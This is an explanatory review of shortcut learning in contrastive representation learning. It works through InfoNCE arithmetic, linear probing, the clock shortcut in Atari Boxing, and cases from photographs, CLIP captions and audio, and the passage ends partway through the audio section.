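# Shortcut learning in contrastive representation learning: how easy features hide the rest

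## How contrastive learning works and what counts as a shortcut

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network receives pairs of related observations, such as two crops of one photograph or two consecutive video frames, and learns to pick each observation's partner out of a set of candidates. The goal is an internal description of an image, a sound or a game screen that is useful for other tasks, such as naming an object or steering an agent. Shortcut learning is the failure in which one easy feature, such as a clock on the screen, is enough to match the pairs, and the network captures little else that those tasks need.

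### The matching task

The encoder is the network that turns an observation into a vector, called the observation's representation. Two observations that belong together form a positive pair. The negatives are the observations that an observation's partner has to be distinguished from.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a simple contrastive method for images. SimCLR takes a batch of N photographs and makes two copies of each, altered by random changes called augmentations, which are cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies of one photograph are a positive pair, and the other 2(N − 1) copies in the batch act as negatives, so a batch of 8,192 photographs supplies 16,382 negatives for every pair. SimCLR also places a small network, the projection head, between the encoder and the loss,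 and discards it after training.

Augmentation determines which features can help with the matching, because only a feature that survives in both copies can distinguish the partner from the negatives. Chen and colleagues found that with any single augmentation, the network could identify positive pairs almost perfectly and still produce poor representations. They suspected that with cropping alone, the network relied on colour, because most patches of a photograph have similar colours and a colour histogram is enough to tell photographs apart. Randomly distorting the colours removes this shortcut. In video, the partner is often a later frame, so any detail that persists or changes predictably from frame to frame can identify it.

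### InfoNCE for a batch of four

The standard loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE, treats the matching as a multiple-choice question. Take one observation, the anchor, and N candidates, of which exactly one is its true partner. The network gives each candidate j a score sⱼ for how well its vector fits the anchor's. In SimCLR the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by a constant called the temperature. With s₊ for the score of the true partner, the loss for this anchor is

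L = −ln [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)) ]

The sum is over all N candidates, including the partner. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right answer, and training lowers the average of L over all anchors.

Suppose a batch holds four pairs of consecutive video frames. Each first frame then has four candidates: its own successor and the successors of the other three. For one anchor, a half-trained encoder might give these scores:

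| Candidate | Score s | exp(s) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True partner | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 |
| Negative A | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Negative B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Negative C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The exponentials add up to 12.11, so the partner's probability is 7.39/12.11 = 0.61 and the loss is −ln 0.61 = 0.49. The loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. An encoder with no useful information would give all four candidates the same score, so each would have a probability of one quarter and the loss would be ln 4 = 1.386. For a perfect and fully confident encoder, the loss would approach zero.

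The same arithmetic shows how an easy feature can leave little loss for other features to reduce. Suppose the frames include a clock with a different reading in each pair, and the encoder registers only the clock, giving the partner a score of 5 and each negative a score of 0. The partner's probability is then 148.4/151.4 = 0.98, and the loss is 0.020. If the encoder also learned the player's position, and this raised the partner's score to 7, the loss would fall by only 0.017 nats, to 0.003. For an encoder that had learned nothing yet, the same two-point increase would cut the loss from 1.386 to 0.341, about sixty times as much. Saturation means that the loss is so near its minimum that learning more features hardly lowers it. It depends on the batch as well as the feature. If two of the four pairs had the same clock reading, the clock could not separate them, and learning position could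 still lower the loss.

### Mutual information and contrastive predictive coding

Van den Oord and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect matching to teach a model more than a shortcut. Their method, contrastive predictive coding, encodes successive pieces of a signal, such as short stretches of speech, and uses a second network to summarise the past in a context vector. The model uses that context to pick out the true encoding of a piece several steps ahead from among negatives. They argued that predicting the later piece in full detail would waste capacity, since an image may hold thousands of bits while its class label, one of 1,024 categories, holds only ten. Distant parts of a signal should share the interesting content, such as the phonemes in speech or the objects in a picture, because local noise does not carry over.

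The measure of what two variables have in common is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, its average uncertainty, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If two frames share a clock with sixty equally likely readings and are otherwise unrelated, their mutual information is ln 60, or about 4.1 nats. An equivalent formula averages ln [p(y | x)/p(y)] over all pairs, where the ratio is the factor by which knowing x changes the probability of y.

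That ratio connects the two ideas. The scores that minimise InfoNCE are those for which exp(s) is proportional to p(y | x)/p(y), so an ideal matcher has in effect learned the ingredient of mutual information. By substituting the ratio into the loss, van den Oord and colleagues arrived at

I(X; Y) ≥ ln N − L

where L is now the average loss. If 0.49 were the average in the example, the two frames would share at least 1.386 − 0.494 = 0.89 nats. Every reduction of the loss raises this lower bound, though never above ln N, and so researchers came to describe contrastive training as maximising mutual information between views.

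High mutual information doesn't guarantee a good representation. Mutual information is a total, so a nat of information about the clock counts as much as a nat about the player's position. The formula gives no extra weight to the features that a later task will need.

### What a linear probe can detect

To find out what a representation contains, researchers freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output to predict some feature, such as the player's horizontal position. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because they measure the model without altering it. A probe computes the probabilities softmax(Wh + b) from the representation h, using a weight matrix W and an offset b. Fitting it is a convex problem, so a poor score doesn't come from training getting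 stuck in a local minimum. A good score should be compared with a baseline, because even layers with random weights can lower the probe's error. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, the error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the feature may be absent from the representation or present in a form that no linear classifier can read. By the data processing inequality, a later layer of a network cannot hold more information about the label than an earlier one. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the probe error on the ImageNet photograph collection dropped from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The later layers had made the information already in the input easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give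 the extreme case of an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. They define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that a restricted family of predictors can achieve. It equals mutual information when every predictor is allowed, and is close to what a linear probe measures when only linear ones are.

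A stronger probe can help distinguish information that is absent from information that a linear probe can't read. On speech, a linear probe of the contrastive predictive coding representation identified the phone, the basic unit of sound, 64.6% of the time. Adding one hidden layer to the probe raised this to 72.5%, so the representation held some information that the linear probe had missed. A network that van den Oord and colleagues trained end to end on the labels reached 74.6%. Chen and colleagues got the opposite result with a version of SimCLR that used rotation as one of its augmentations. A classifier with a hidden layer could tell which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time from the representation before the projection head, but only 25.6% of the time from the output after it, where guessing gives 25%. Chance-level accuracy with a non-linear probe is much better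 evidence that information is absent, though the cipher example shows that it isn't proof.

Accuracy at the matching task cannot replace a probe. Chen and colleagues' best temperature setting, with vectors scaled to equal length, gave 87.8% matching accuracy and 64.4% probe accuracy on ImageNet. A variant without that scaling gave 92.1% matching accuracy but 57.0% probe accuracy.

### Shortcuts, suppression and collapse

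The word "shortcut" comes from work on networks trained with labels. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use it for a decision rule that succeeds on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a toy network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned location instead of shape. When location no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy fell to chance. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the right basis for the decision, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

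In contrastive learning, the intended solution is harder to identify because it depends on tasks that come after training. A shortcut feature is one that is easy to learn and enough to lower the training loss, but of little use for those tasks. A salient feature is one that later tasks may need, such as a player's position, even if it fills few pixels. Whether a feature is a shortcut or salient therefore depends on the task. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) found contrastive encoders that captured the clock in the game Boxing but largely missed the boxers' positions. The clock is a shortcut if the goal is to train an agent to fight, but it is the right feature for a program that has to tell how much of the round remains.

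Feature suppression is the failure of a representation to encode one shared feature because another is already enough to keep the loss low. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the failure separately from its cause. An encoder suppresses a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if it maps inputs with different values to regions that don't overlap. Many encoders will fall between these extremes, so experiments report how accurately a probe can predict the feature from the vectors.

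The rest of the definition needs separate evidence. The feature must be shared by both views, so the rotation missing from SimCLR's output does not qualify, because training required copies with different rotations to match. A poor probe score also cannot show that a rival feature caused the loss. Showing that requires a comparison in which only the rival changes. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) made this comparison by adding competing features to images and varying how much information they carried.

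Suppression is different from collapse, though the two are easy to confuse. In total collapse, the encoder gives every input the same vector. All four scores in the worked example would then be equal and the loss would stay at ln 4, so the negatives make total collapse a bad solution. An encoder that suppresses a feature, however, can have a loss close to zero. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* that a milder form, dimensional collapse, can occur even with negatives. The vectors differ from one another but occupy only some of the available dimensions, as they did in a SimCLR model with a 128-dimensional output. Counting the empty dimensions does not reveal which feature of the scene, if any, is missing.

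Class collapse is the loss of differences within a class in supervised contrastive learning, where any two examples with the same label count as a positive pair. For example, an encoder might separate dogs from cats but lose the difference between fluffy dogs and smooth ones. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) defines class collapse as occurring when no linear classifier can predict the subclass better than a coin toss. The researchers trained a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and probed it for the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then declined, while accuracy on the broad classes did not drop. In class collapse, the labels make merging subclasses a good solution on the training data. Suppression can happen without labels, and it may remove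 the features that distinguish the classes themselves.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for suppression. The first, loose bounds, is that InfoNCE gives a lower bound on mutual information that can lie far below the true value, so the training signal can run out while the views still share features the encoder has not learned. The second is that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or omits a feature. The third, gradient starvation, is that examples the network already handles correctly through one feature stop supplying the training signal it would need to learn another.

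## The clock in Atari Boxing

In the Atari 2600 game Boxing, two boxers seen from above move around a ring while the screen shows their scores and a clock with the time left in the round. Anand and colleagues trained several kinds of encoder on frames from this game and 21 others, and found their clearest case of a shortcut in Boxing. Their 2019 study extended research on shortcuts to visual reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards and see their surroundings only as images.

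### A benchmark built from the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, which store a running game's variables, such as the position of each figure and the time on the clock. Anand and colleagues used annotated source code to find which byte holds which variable. They then wrote a program, the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, that labels every frame with the variables' true values. It covers 308 variables in 22 games, in five categories: the position of the figure the player controls, the positions of small objects such as balls and missiles, the positions of other figures, counters and displays such as scores and clocks, and a miscellaneous group that includes room numbers and the state of individual bricks. The seven variables for Boxing are the two coordinates of each boxer, the two scores and the clock.

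The labels do not cover everything on the screen. *OCAtari* (2023), a later set of tools for finding objects in Atari games, lists several games with incomplete labels, such as Space Invaders, where the shields are unlabeled, but the list does not include Boxing.

To compare methods, Anand and colleagues first trained each encoder without labels, on frames from an agent that acted at random. All the encoders had the same convolutional architecture and produced vectors of 256 numbers. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a separate linear probe for every variable, using 35,000 frames for training and 10,000 for testing. Each probe chose among 256 answers because a byte can hold 256 values. The researchers left out variables that hardly changed during play and made sure that no test frame duplicated a training frame.

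Each probe's score is its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the probe is right when it predicts a value) and recall (what fraction of that value's occurrences it finds). A perfect score is 1. F1 suits variables that hold one value most of the time, because a probe cannot score well by always guessing the most common value. In Boxing, that strategy scored 0.01, averaged over the game's three categories of variable. An untrained encoder with random weights scored 0.19, and a network trained directly on the labels scored 0.83.

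A reviewer of the paper by Anand and colleagues pointed out that the test's 256-way classifier treats neighbouring positions as unrelated answers, so an error of a few pixels counts as a complete miss. A representation could therefore encode a boxer's rough location and still get a low score. The methods can still be compared, because all of them were given the same test and some scored above 0.5 on the same coordinates.

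### Contrasting patches instead of whole frames

The method that Anand and colleagues proposed is Spatiotemporal Deep InfoMax, or ST-DIM. It uses consecutive frames as positive pairs but matches small patches of the picture as well as the frame as a whole. Write z(t) for the encoder's output vector for frame t, and p(t, m, n) for the vector that describes the patch at row m and column n. The patch vectors come from an intermediate layer of the same encoder, and each depends on only about a sixteenth of the screen. ST-DIM computes two scores for every patch location:

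global score = z(t)ᵀ W₁ p(t+1, m, n)

local score = p(t, m, n)ᵀ W₂ p(t+1, m, n)

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices that the network learns along with the encoder. The global score measures how well the whole current frame predicts one patch of the next frame, and the local score measures how well a patch predicts the patch at the same location in the next frame. Each score enters an InfoNCE loss in which the candidates are the patches at the same location in the true next frame and in other frames. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all locations. The probes take only z(t) as input, which the global loss trains directly.

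For comparison, the researchers also trained Global-T-DIM, an ablation that removes the patches and compares whole frames with each other. The encoder therefore has one matching problem per pair of frames instead of one per location.

That difference matters if the screen contains a clock. In slides about the work, Anand and colleagues wrote that an encoder matching whole frames can "cheat" by concentrating on one predictable factor. With patches, encoding that one factor is no longer enough to minimize the whole loss. A patch in the middle of the ring contains no digits, and the time on the clock does little to identify which candidate patch comes next. The loss for that location stays high until z(t) contains information about where the boxers are. Some patches, such as those of bare canvas, look the same in every frame and so provide no training signal. With 64 candidates, their loss stays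 at ln 64, or 4.16 nats.

Anand and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for replacing one large estimate of mutual information with many small ones. They expected bounds on mutual information to be loosest when the true value is large.

### The scores in Boxing

Besides the two versions of their own method, Anand and colleagues tested contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which also works with whole-frame vectors. They also tested two methods that learn from pixels and use no negatives. Pixel prediction predicts the next frame, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses a frame and reconstructs it. The table gives the F1 score for each variable in Boxing.

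| Variable | ST-DIM | Global-T-DIM | CPC | Pixel prediction | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Player's score | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Opponent's score | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Player x | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Player y | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Opponent x | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Opponent y | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

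CPC and Global-T-DIM encode the clock better than any other variable and score below 0.2 on all four coordinates. Pixel prediction shows the reverse pattern, scoring 0.27 on the clock and between 0.42 and 0.54 on the coordinates. The boxers' positions are therefore not too hard for this encoder architecture to capture and a linear probe to recover. Even the VAE, the weakest method overall in Boxing, averages 0.26 on the coordinates, compared with 0.11 for CPC and 0.15 for Global-T-DIM.

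The whole-frame methods learn more than the clock. Global-T-DIM reaches 0.74 on the opponent's score, slightly more than ST-DIM, and CPC reaches 0.59 and 0.56 on the two scores. The slides by Anand and colleagues propose a test of whether a representation can capture more than just the clock, and on these figures both whole-frame methods would pass. They encode the counters but miss the boxers. The counters may not be fully independent of one another, though. A score never falls during a round, so it roughly indicates how much time has passed, and a probe can guess part of the score from the clock alone.

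ST-DIM does well on positions only in comparison with the other contrastive methods. Its coordinates average 0.46, about the same as pixel prediction's 0.47, while its counters average 0.83. The reviewer who questioned the 256-way probe also remarked that ST-DIM's scores on the boxers' coordinates were not superior. Contrasting patches instead of whole frames closed most of the gap with pixel prediction, but positions were still harder to read than the clock.

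### How typical Boxing is

Over the whole benchmark, CPC does not look like a method that ignores what matters in a game. Its average F1 is 0.60, against 0.58 for pixel prediction and 0.68 for ST-DIM, and it beats pixel prediction in 16 of the 22 games. Anand and colleagues also report averages for each category of variable:

| Category | Untrained encoder | Pixel prediction | CPC | Global-T-DIM | ST-DIM | Trained on labels |
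|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Player's figure | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Other figures | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Counters and displays | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Counters get the highest or nearly the highest score in every column, including the one for the untrained encoder. Digits in a fixed place are easy for a linear probe to read, so any bias from the contrastive loss has to be measured against that baseline. The gap between counters and the player's figure is 0.27 for the untrained encoder, 0.28 for both pixel prediction and ST-DIM, 0.33 for Global-T-DIM and 0.40 for CPC. Whole-frame contrast seems to favour counters across the benchmark, but far less than in Boxing, where the gap is about 0.53 for both Global-T-DIM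 and CPC.

A random agent sees only part of a game, which might distort these figures. In *Reasoning-Modulated Representations*, a later contrastive study on Atari, Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021) warned that random play may never reach many relevant situations, so they collected their data with a strong pretrained agent. Anand and colleagues had partly dealt with this problem in their appendix by repeating the test on frames from an agent they had trained for 50 million steps, with 20% random actions mixed in for variety. All three averages fell, to 0.56 for CPC, 0.54 for pixel prediction and 0.61 for ST-DIM, and the order of these methods stayed the same in every category. In Boxing, CPC scored 0.32, barely above the untrained encoder's 0.30, while pixel prediction reached 0.57 and ST-DIM 0.66. So CPC's weakness in Boxing is not an artefact of random play. It is unclear whether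 the clock was again CPC's best variable, because the appendix gives only one average per game for this data.

In the same appendix, the researchers probed the features of their reward-trained agents, and Boxing scored 0.12, less than half the score of the untrained encoder. This result, which they call preliminary, suggests that a network can learn to act from rewards without representing the game's variables in a form that a linear probe can read. The boxers' absence from CPC's vectors therefore does not by itself prove that an agent using those vectors would fight badly. Another reviewer of the paper by Anand and colleagues asked for this link between probe scores and performance on later tasks. *APF+* (2025), a study of game-playing agents, has a suitable set-up for testing it, in which the same agent can receive either ST-DIM's vectors or the true values from the console's memory.

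### What the ablation isolates

Anand and colleagues attribute the Boxing result to saturation, arguing that the time on the clock alone is enough to match frames almost perfectly. They connect this to loose bounds on mutual information and to gradient starvation, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

The best evidence for their explanation is the comparison between ST-DIM and Global-T-DIM. The two methods share the encoder, the training frames and the InfoNCE loss, whereas CPC differs from ST-DIM in several ways, including its use of longer sequences. Adding patches raised the average score over the four coordinates from 0.15 to 0.46. Patch-level contrast therefore appears to have caused the improvement in positions, although this comparison relies on single reported scores.

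These results do not show that the clock caused the deficit, because both encoders saw the clock throughout and the researchers did not report a run without it. Patches could also help because a whole-frame loss does not penalise an encoder for missing what happens in some parts of the picture, a reason Anand and colleagues give when they discuss small objects. If so, giving every location its own loss would improve the encoding of positions in any game, with or without a clock.

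The other games suggest that this second effect is real. ST-DIM scored higher than Global-T-DIM in all 22 games. The largest difference was 0.26, in both Boxing and Demon Attack, a shooting game with no clock, so patches can make a large difference without one. Boxing is still unusual in how well the whole-frame encoders learned the counters while missing the figures, and the clock explanation accounts best for that pattern.

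Two more variants of ST-DIM narrow down which parts of it matter. Static-DIM, which leaves out the temporal part, scored 0.09 in Boxing and 0.26 on average, well below the untrained encoder's 0.19 and 0.44, so contrast over space does not help unless the encoder also has to match frames over time. The second variant keeps both space and time but replaces InfoNCE with a loss based on a different measure of dependence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It scored 0.61 in Boxing, slightly above ST-DIM's 0.58, but averaged 0.58 over all games, against ST-DIM's 0.68. The protection in Boxing seems to come from matching patches over time, with either loss.

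Anand and colleagues report probe scores, not values of the contrastive loss, so it is also unknown how close the clock brings the loss to saturation. For a rough estimate, suppose the clock has sixty equally likely readings and both frames of a pair always show the same one. In a batch of 64, about one of the 63 negatives will on average share the anchor's reading. An encoder that registers only the clock would then lower the loss from 4.16 to about 0.60 nats. The boxers' positions could lower it further by helping to separate frames with the same reading. If the clock works as a shortcut under these assumptions, it must be because this remaining gain is small or because the encoder is slow to learn the positions.

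### The claim about high-entropy features

Anand and colleagues conclude more broadly from the contrast with pixel prediction that contrastive methods tend to capture high-entropy features, however few pixels they fill, while pixel-based methods tend to capture large, low-entropy objects. The clock fits this pattern well because its digits change constantly, which helps to tell frames apart. The digits also occupy a tiny part of the screen, so drawing them wrongly adds almost nothing to a model's pixel error.

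The other numbers fit less well. Pixel prediction's highest result in Boxing is 0.58, for the opponent's score, which is also a small counter. Over all games, it also does much better on counters (0.76) than on the player's character (0.48). The paper does not give the entropy of individual variables, although a reviewer had suggested an overview of how each one is distributed. A boxer can stand at many positions, so it is not obvious that a coordinate has lower entropy than a score.

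A feature helps with the matching only if both observations share it, so high entropy alone is not enough. A dot that took a new random colour in every frame would have high entropy but be useless. The clock takes many values, and its next reading is almost certain given the current one. It has another advantage in the set-up Anand and colleagues describe, where the negatives are frames from other moments of the same episode. A boxer may return to the same spot many times, but once the clock has moved on, its old reading does not return during that round.

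The clock is also easier to learn than the boxers, because its digits always appear in the same place and in the same shapes, while the boxers move about and change shape as they punch. The clock therefore has many values, near-perfect predictability and a simple appearance, and a comparison within one game cannot show which of these matters. It is reasonable to call the clock "high-entropy", but the Boxing scores do not show that entropy is the cause.

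### Later work on the benchmark

Researchers have returned to these games several times, mostly to improve on ST-DIM. In *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) retrained it on 19 of the games with an output of 16,384 numbers instead of 256. The Boxing score rose only from 0.58 to 0.61, so the variables that ST-DIM still gets wrong are probably not due to the vector being too small. Their own method, which divides the output among four separate heads, reached 0.64. Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2024) raised this to 0.69 in *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* by adding a loss term that encourages the network to spread its vectors over more directions.

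Neither paper retests the observation about the clock. Both took CPC's score of 0.29 in Boxing from the 2019 study instead of rerunning the method, neither includes Global-T-DIM, and both give a single average for the game. ST-DIM's result has been stable across studies, but the evidence that the whole-frame methods fail still comes from the original runs. *Slot Contrastive Networks* (2020) can't retest the observation either, because it uses the same labels for 20 games but keeps only the x and y coordinates of objects, which leaves out the clock.

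In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2023) ran the closest later experiment to hiding the clock. They covered random pixels with noise, which damages the clock and the boxers alike. On clean frames, their rerun of ST-DIM scored 0.59 in Boxing, close to the original result. When they hid 40% of the pixels in the frames used for probing, an encoder trained only on clean frames dropped to 0.11, while one also trained on masked frames reached 0.53. They suggest that easy features such as the clock contribute to the failures. But a network trained directly on the labels, with no contrastive loss for the clock to saturate, dropped to 0.10 under the same conditions, so the noise itself is the simpler explanation for both drops.

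A simple, direct test would be to train Global-T-DIM on the same frames with and without a working clock. A reviewer of the paper by Anand and colleagues had asked whether patches make the method less susceptible to distractors, and how this could be shown. *HackAtari* (2024) modifies Atari games by overwriting chosen bytes of memory at every step, which might be enough to hold the clock still, but painting over the digits in recorded frames would be simpler. If the clock suppresses the boxers, the result for their coordinates should rise from 0.15 towards ST-DIM's 0.46 without a working clock. If it stays near 0.15, either whole-frame matching is poor at encoding positions or the model is using the two on-screen scores as the shortcut instead. Another run with the scores also hidden would distinguish these two explanations.

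## Shortcuts found in natural images, captions, sound and medical data

Photographs, web captions and sound recordings are messier than the simple drawn screen of Boxing, but researchers have found cues in them that work much like the game's clock. Nobody added these cues as a test. The strength of the evidence varies, because some researchers only noticed a cue, while others changed the data and retrained the network.

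### Lens colour in patch-position prediction

An early case, from before InfoNCE, is *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015), which trained a network on pairs of square patches from the same photograph. The second patch came from one of the eight positions around the first, and the network had to identify which one. The researchers hoped that this would require it to recognise objects and their parts. Choosing among eight fixed answers isn't contrastive learning, but it can fail in the same way if some other cue reveals the position.

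They had also considered a task closer to contrastive learning, in which the network would distinguish intact images from images with one patch taken from another photograph. They rejected it because the network could solve it using colour and lighting alone. In the task they chose, lines and textures might continue from one patch into the next, so they left a gap of about half a patch's width and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

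Chromatic aberration, a lens defect, provided an unforeseen shortcut. A lens focuses different wavelengths differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image comes out slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. The resulting colour fringes depend on where a patch lies relative to the centre of the lens. A network can use these fringes to locate both patches and work out their relative position without recognising anything in them.

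The researchers became suspicious when the network matched patches from the same part of the frame regardless of content. To check, they trained another network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green–magenta component of every pixel's colour, which hardly changes how a photograph looks, raised the error to 0.321. Colour therefore revealed a patch's position in some photographs. The size of the effect is uncertain because selecting the best 10% makes the error look lower in both conditions, and removing the green–magenta component also removes some ordinary colour information, such as the green of grass.

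The experiment shows that a network can learn the cue, but not that the cue kept the original network from learning about objects. Doersch and colleagues report no object detection result for a network pretrained on uncorrected colour. Average precision was 45.7% after pretraining with the green–magenta correction and 46.3% when they instead dropped two of the three colour channels from each patch. The same network without pretraining reached 39.8%.

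*Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017) also shows a drawback of removing colour. Its task compares tiles of an image with a shrunken copy of the whole, and the network can use differences in their colour fringes as a shortcut. Using grayscale images 67% of the time improved the network's performance, but removing colour entirely made its features less useful for other tasks. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) proposes blurring the colour channels and leaving the brightness sharp as a compromise.

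Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, listed further exploits of this kind, with fixes for some. Cropping removes black borders, and stabilisation removes camera movement in films. They listed no fix for scenes with one dominant agent or object. They call the search for such exploits cumbersome and note that it takes expert knowledge.

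Explanation methods, which trace a model's output back to parts of its input, can make the search for shortcuts more systematic. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used them to show that unsupervised models often get correct results by relying on spurious cues. These methods can reveal that a model relies on a cue, but only retraining without the cue can show what else the encoder would have learned.

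### Colour histograms in SimCLR

That comparison exists for SimCLR and the colour-histogram shortcut, which colour distortion is meant to remove. In *Advancing Self-Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning with SimCLR*, Chen and Hinton (2020) warn that without the distortion a model might rely only on colour and ignore features that generalise better.

*Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) measures how much this matters. It introduces BYOL, a method without negatives in which a network learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The researchers trained BYOL and their own version of SimCLR for 300 passes through ImageNet with different sets of augmentations, then fitted linear probes to predict the object's class. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

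| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| No colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Random crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Removing colour distortion lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 22.2 percentage points, and removing every other augmentation except cropping lowered it by only another 5.4. The encoder, data and labels were the same in every run, so they cannot explain the drop.

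Besides hiding the histogram, colour distortion makes the training images more varied and teaches the network that an object can appear in different colours. BYOL lost 9.1 points without it, so part of the benefit probably doesn't depend on negatives. *Bootstrap your own latent* attributes BYOL's smaller drop to its training target. The network has to predict whatever its slowly updated copy encodes, so training can still favour other features when both crops share a histogram. The other 13 points that SimCLR lost fit the histogram explanation, but the two methods also differ in architecture, and the probes measured object classes, not colour. A probe for the histogram would show whether the encoder trained without colour distortion had learned colour in place of objects.

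### Captions that repeat printed text

CLIP, a contrastive model from OpenAI, learns from images and their captions. An image and its caption form a positive pair, and the other captions in the batch are negatives. If a caption repeats words printed in the image, such as the title on a book cover, the model can find the match by reading those words.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) looked for captions that repeat text shown in the image. They searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image–caption pairs from the web. Text-recognition software found writing in 54.6% of the images. In 33% of all pairs, the caption repeated at least one recognised word exactly. About 15% of all caption words were exact matches, and about 30% matched when the researchers allowed for recognition errors.

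Filtering with CLIP may have raised these figures. LAION-2B includes only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity score of at least 0.28, so any preference CLIP has for printed text would have affected which pairs were kept. In Conceptual 12M, a smaller collection filtered with fixed rules instead of CLIP, exact matches account for only 6% of caption words. The collections differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

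To test whether the trained model uses the text in images, Lin and colleagues painted over the text. The average similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over the areas where other images had text, the average fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture. The average without text was still above 0.28, which suggests that CLIP had also learned other things about these images.

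They then trained new CLIP models on different selections of three million pairs each. The table shows how often a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder matched ImageNet photographs to the right class name without further training.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text | 7.1% |
| Images with text, no word repeated in the caption | 19.3% |
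| At least 30% of caption words repeated | 3.1% |
| All caption words repeated | 1.2% |

Printed text did little harm when the captions didn't repeat it. The number of pairs and the encoder were the same in every row, so neither explains the differences, but poor captions might. A caption whose words are all printed in the image may not describe the objects in it, and then the pair has no shared object feature to suppress. Captions also tend to be shorter in the selections with more repetition. The lowest scores therefore combine the effects of a shortcut and of uninformative captions. A cleaner test would keep the same captions and erase the repeated words from the images before training. Lin and colleagues erased text to test existing models and to select data, but did not train on the altered images.

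With the dataset size fixed at 12 million pairs, leaving out images with text raised ImageNet accuracy from 36.0% to 40.9%. A larger model was trained on 107 million pairs without detected text. On pictures of single words, its average similarity between picture and word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP, so it had a much weaker tendency to match images with the words written in them. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on nearly four times as many pairs.

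Reading text in images also helps with some tasks. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, another image–text model, on three million pairs in which at least 30% of the caption's words also appeared as text in the image. Its accuracy on questions about text in images was 19.3%, compared with 15.4% when trained on a random selection of pairs, but its accuracy on general questions about images was lower, at 67.4% compared with 71.1%.

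### Emotion in an audio corpus

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) reports a case in which a model missed a feature and adding data that mention it did not help. The model combines a frozen image–text model with a trainable audio part to place sound clips and their captions in one vector space. Adding a large set of spoken words and read speech brought its training corpus to 888,800 clips.

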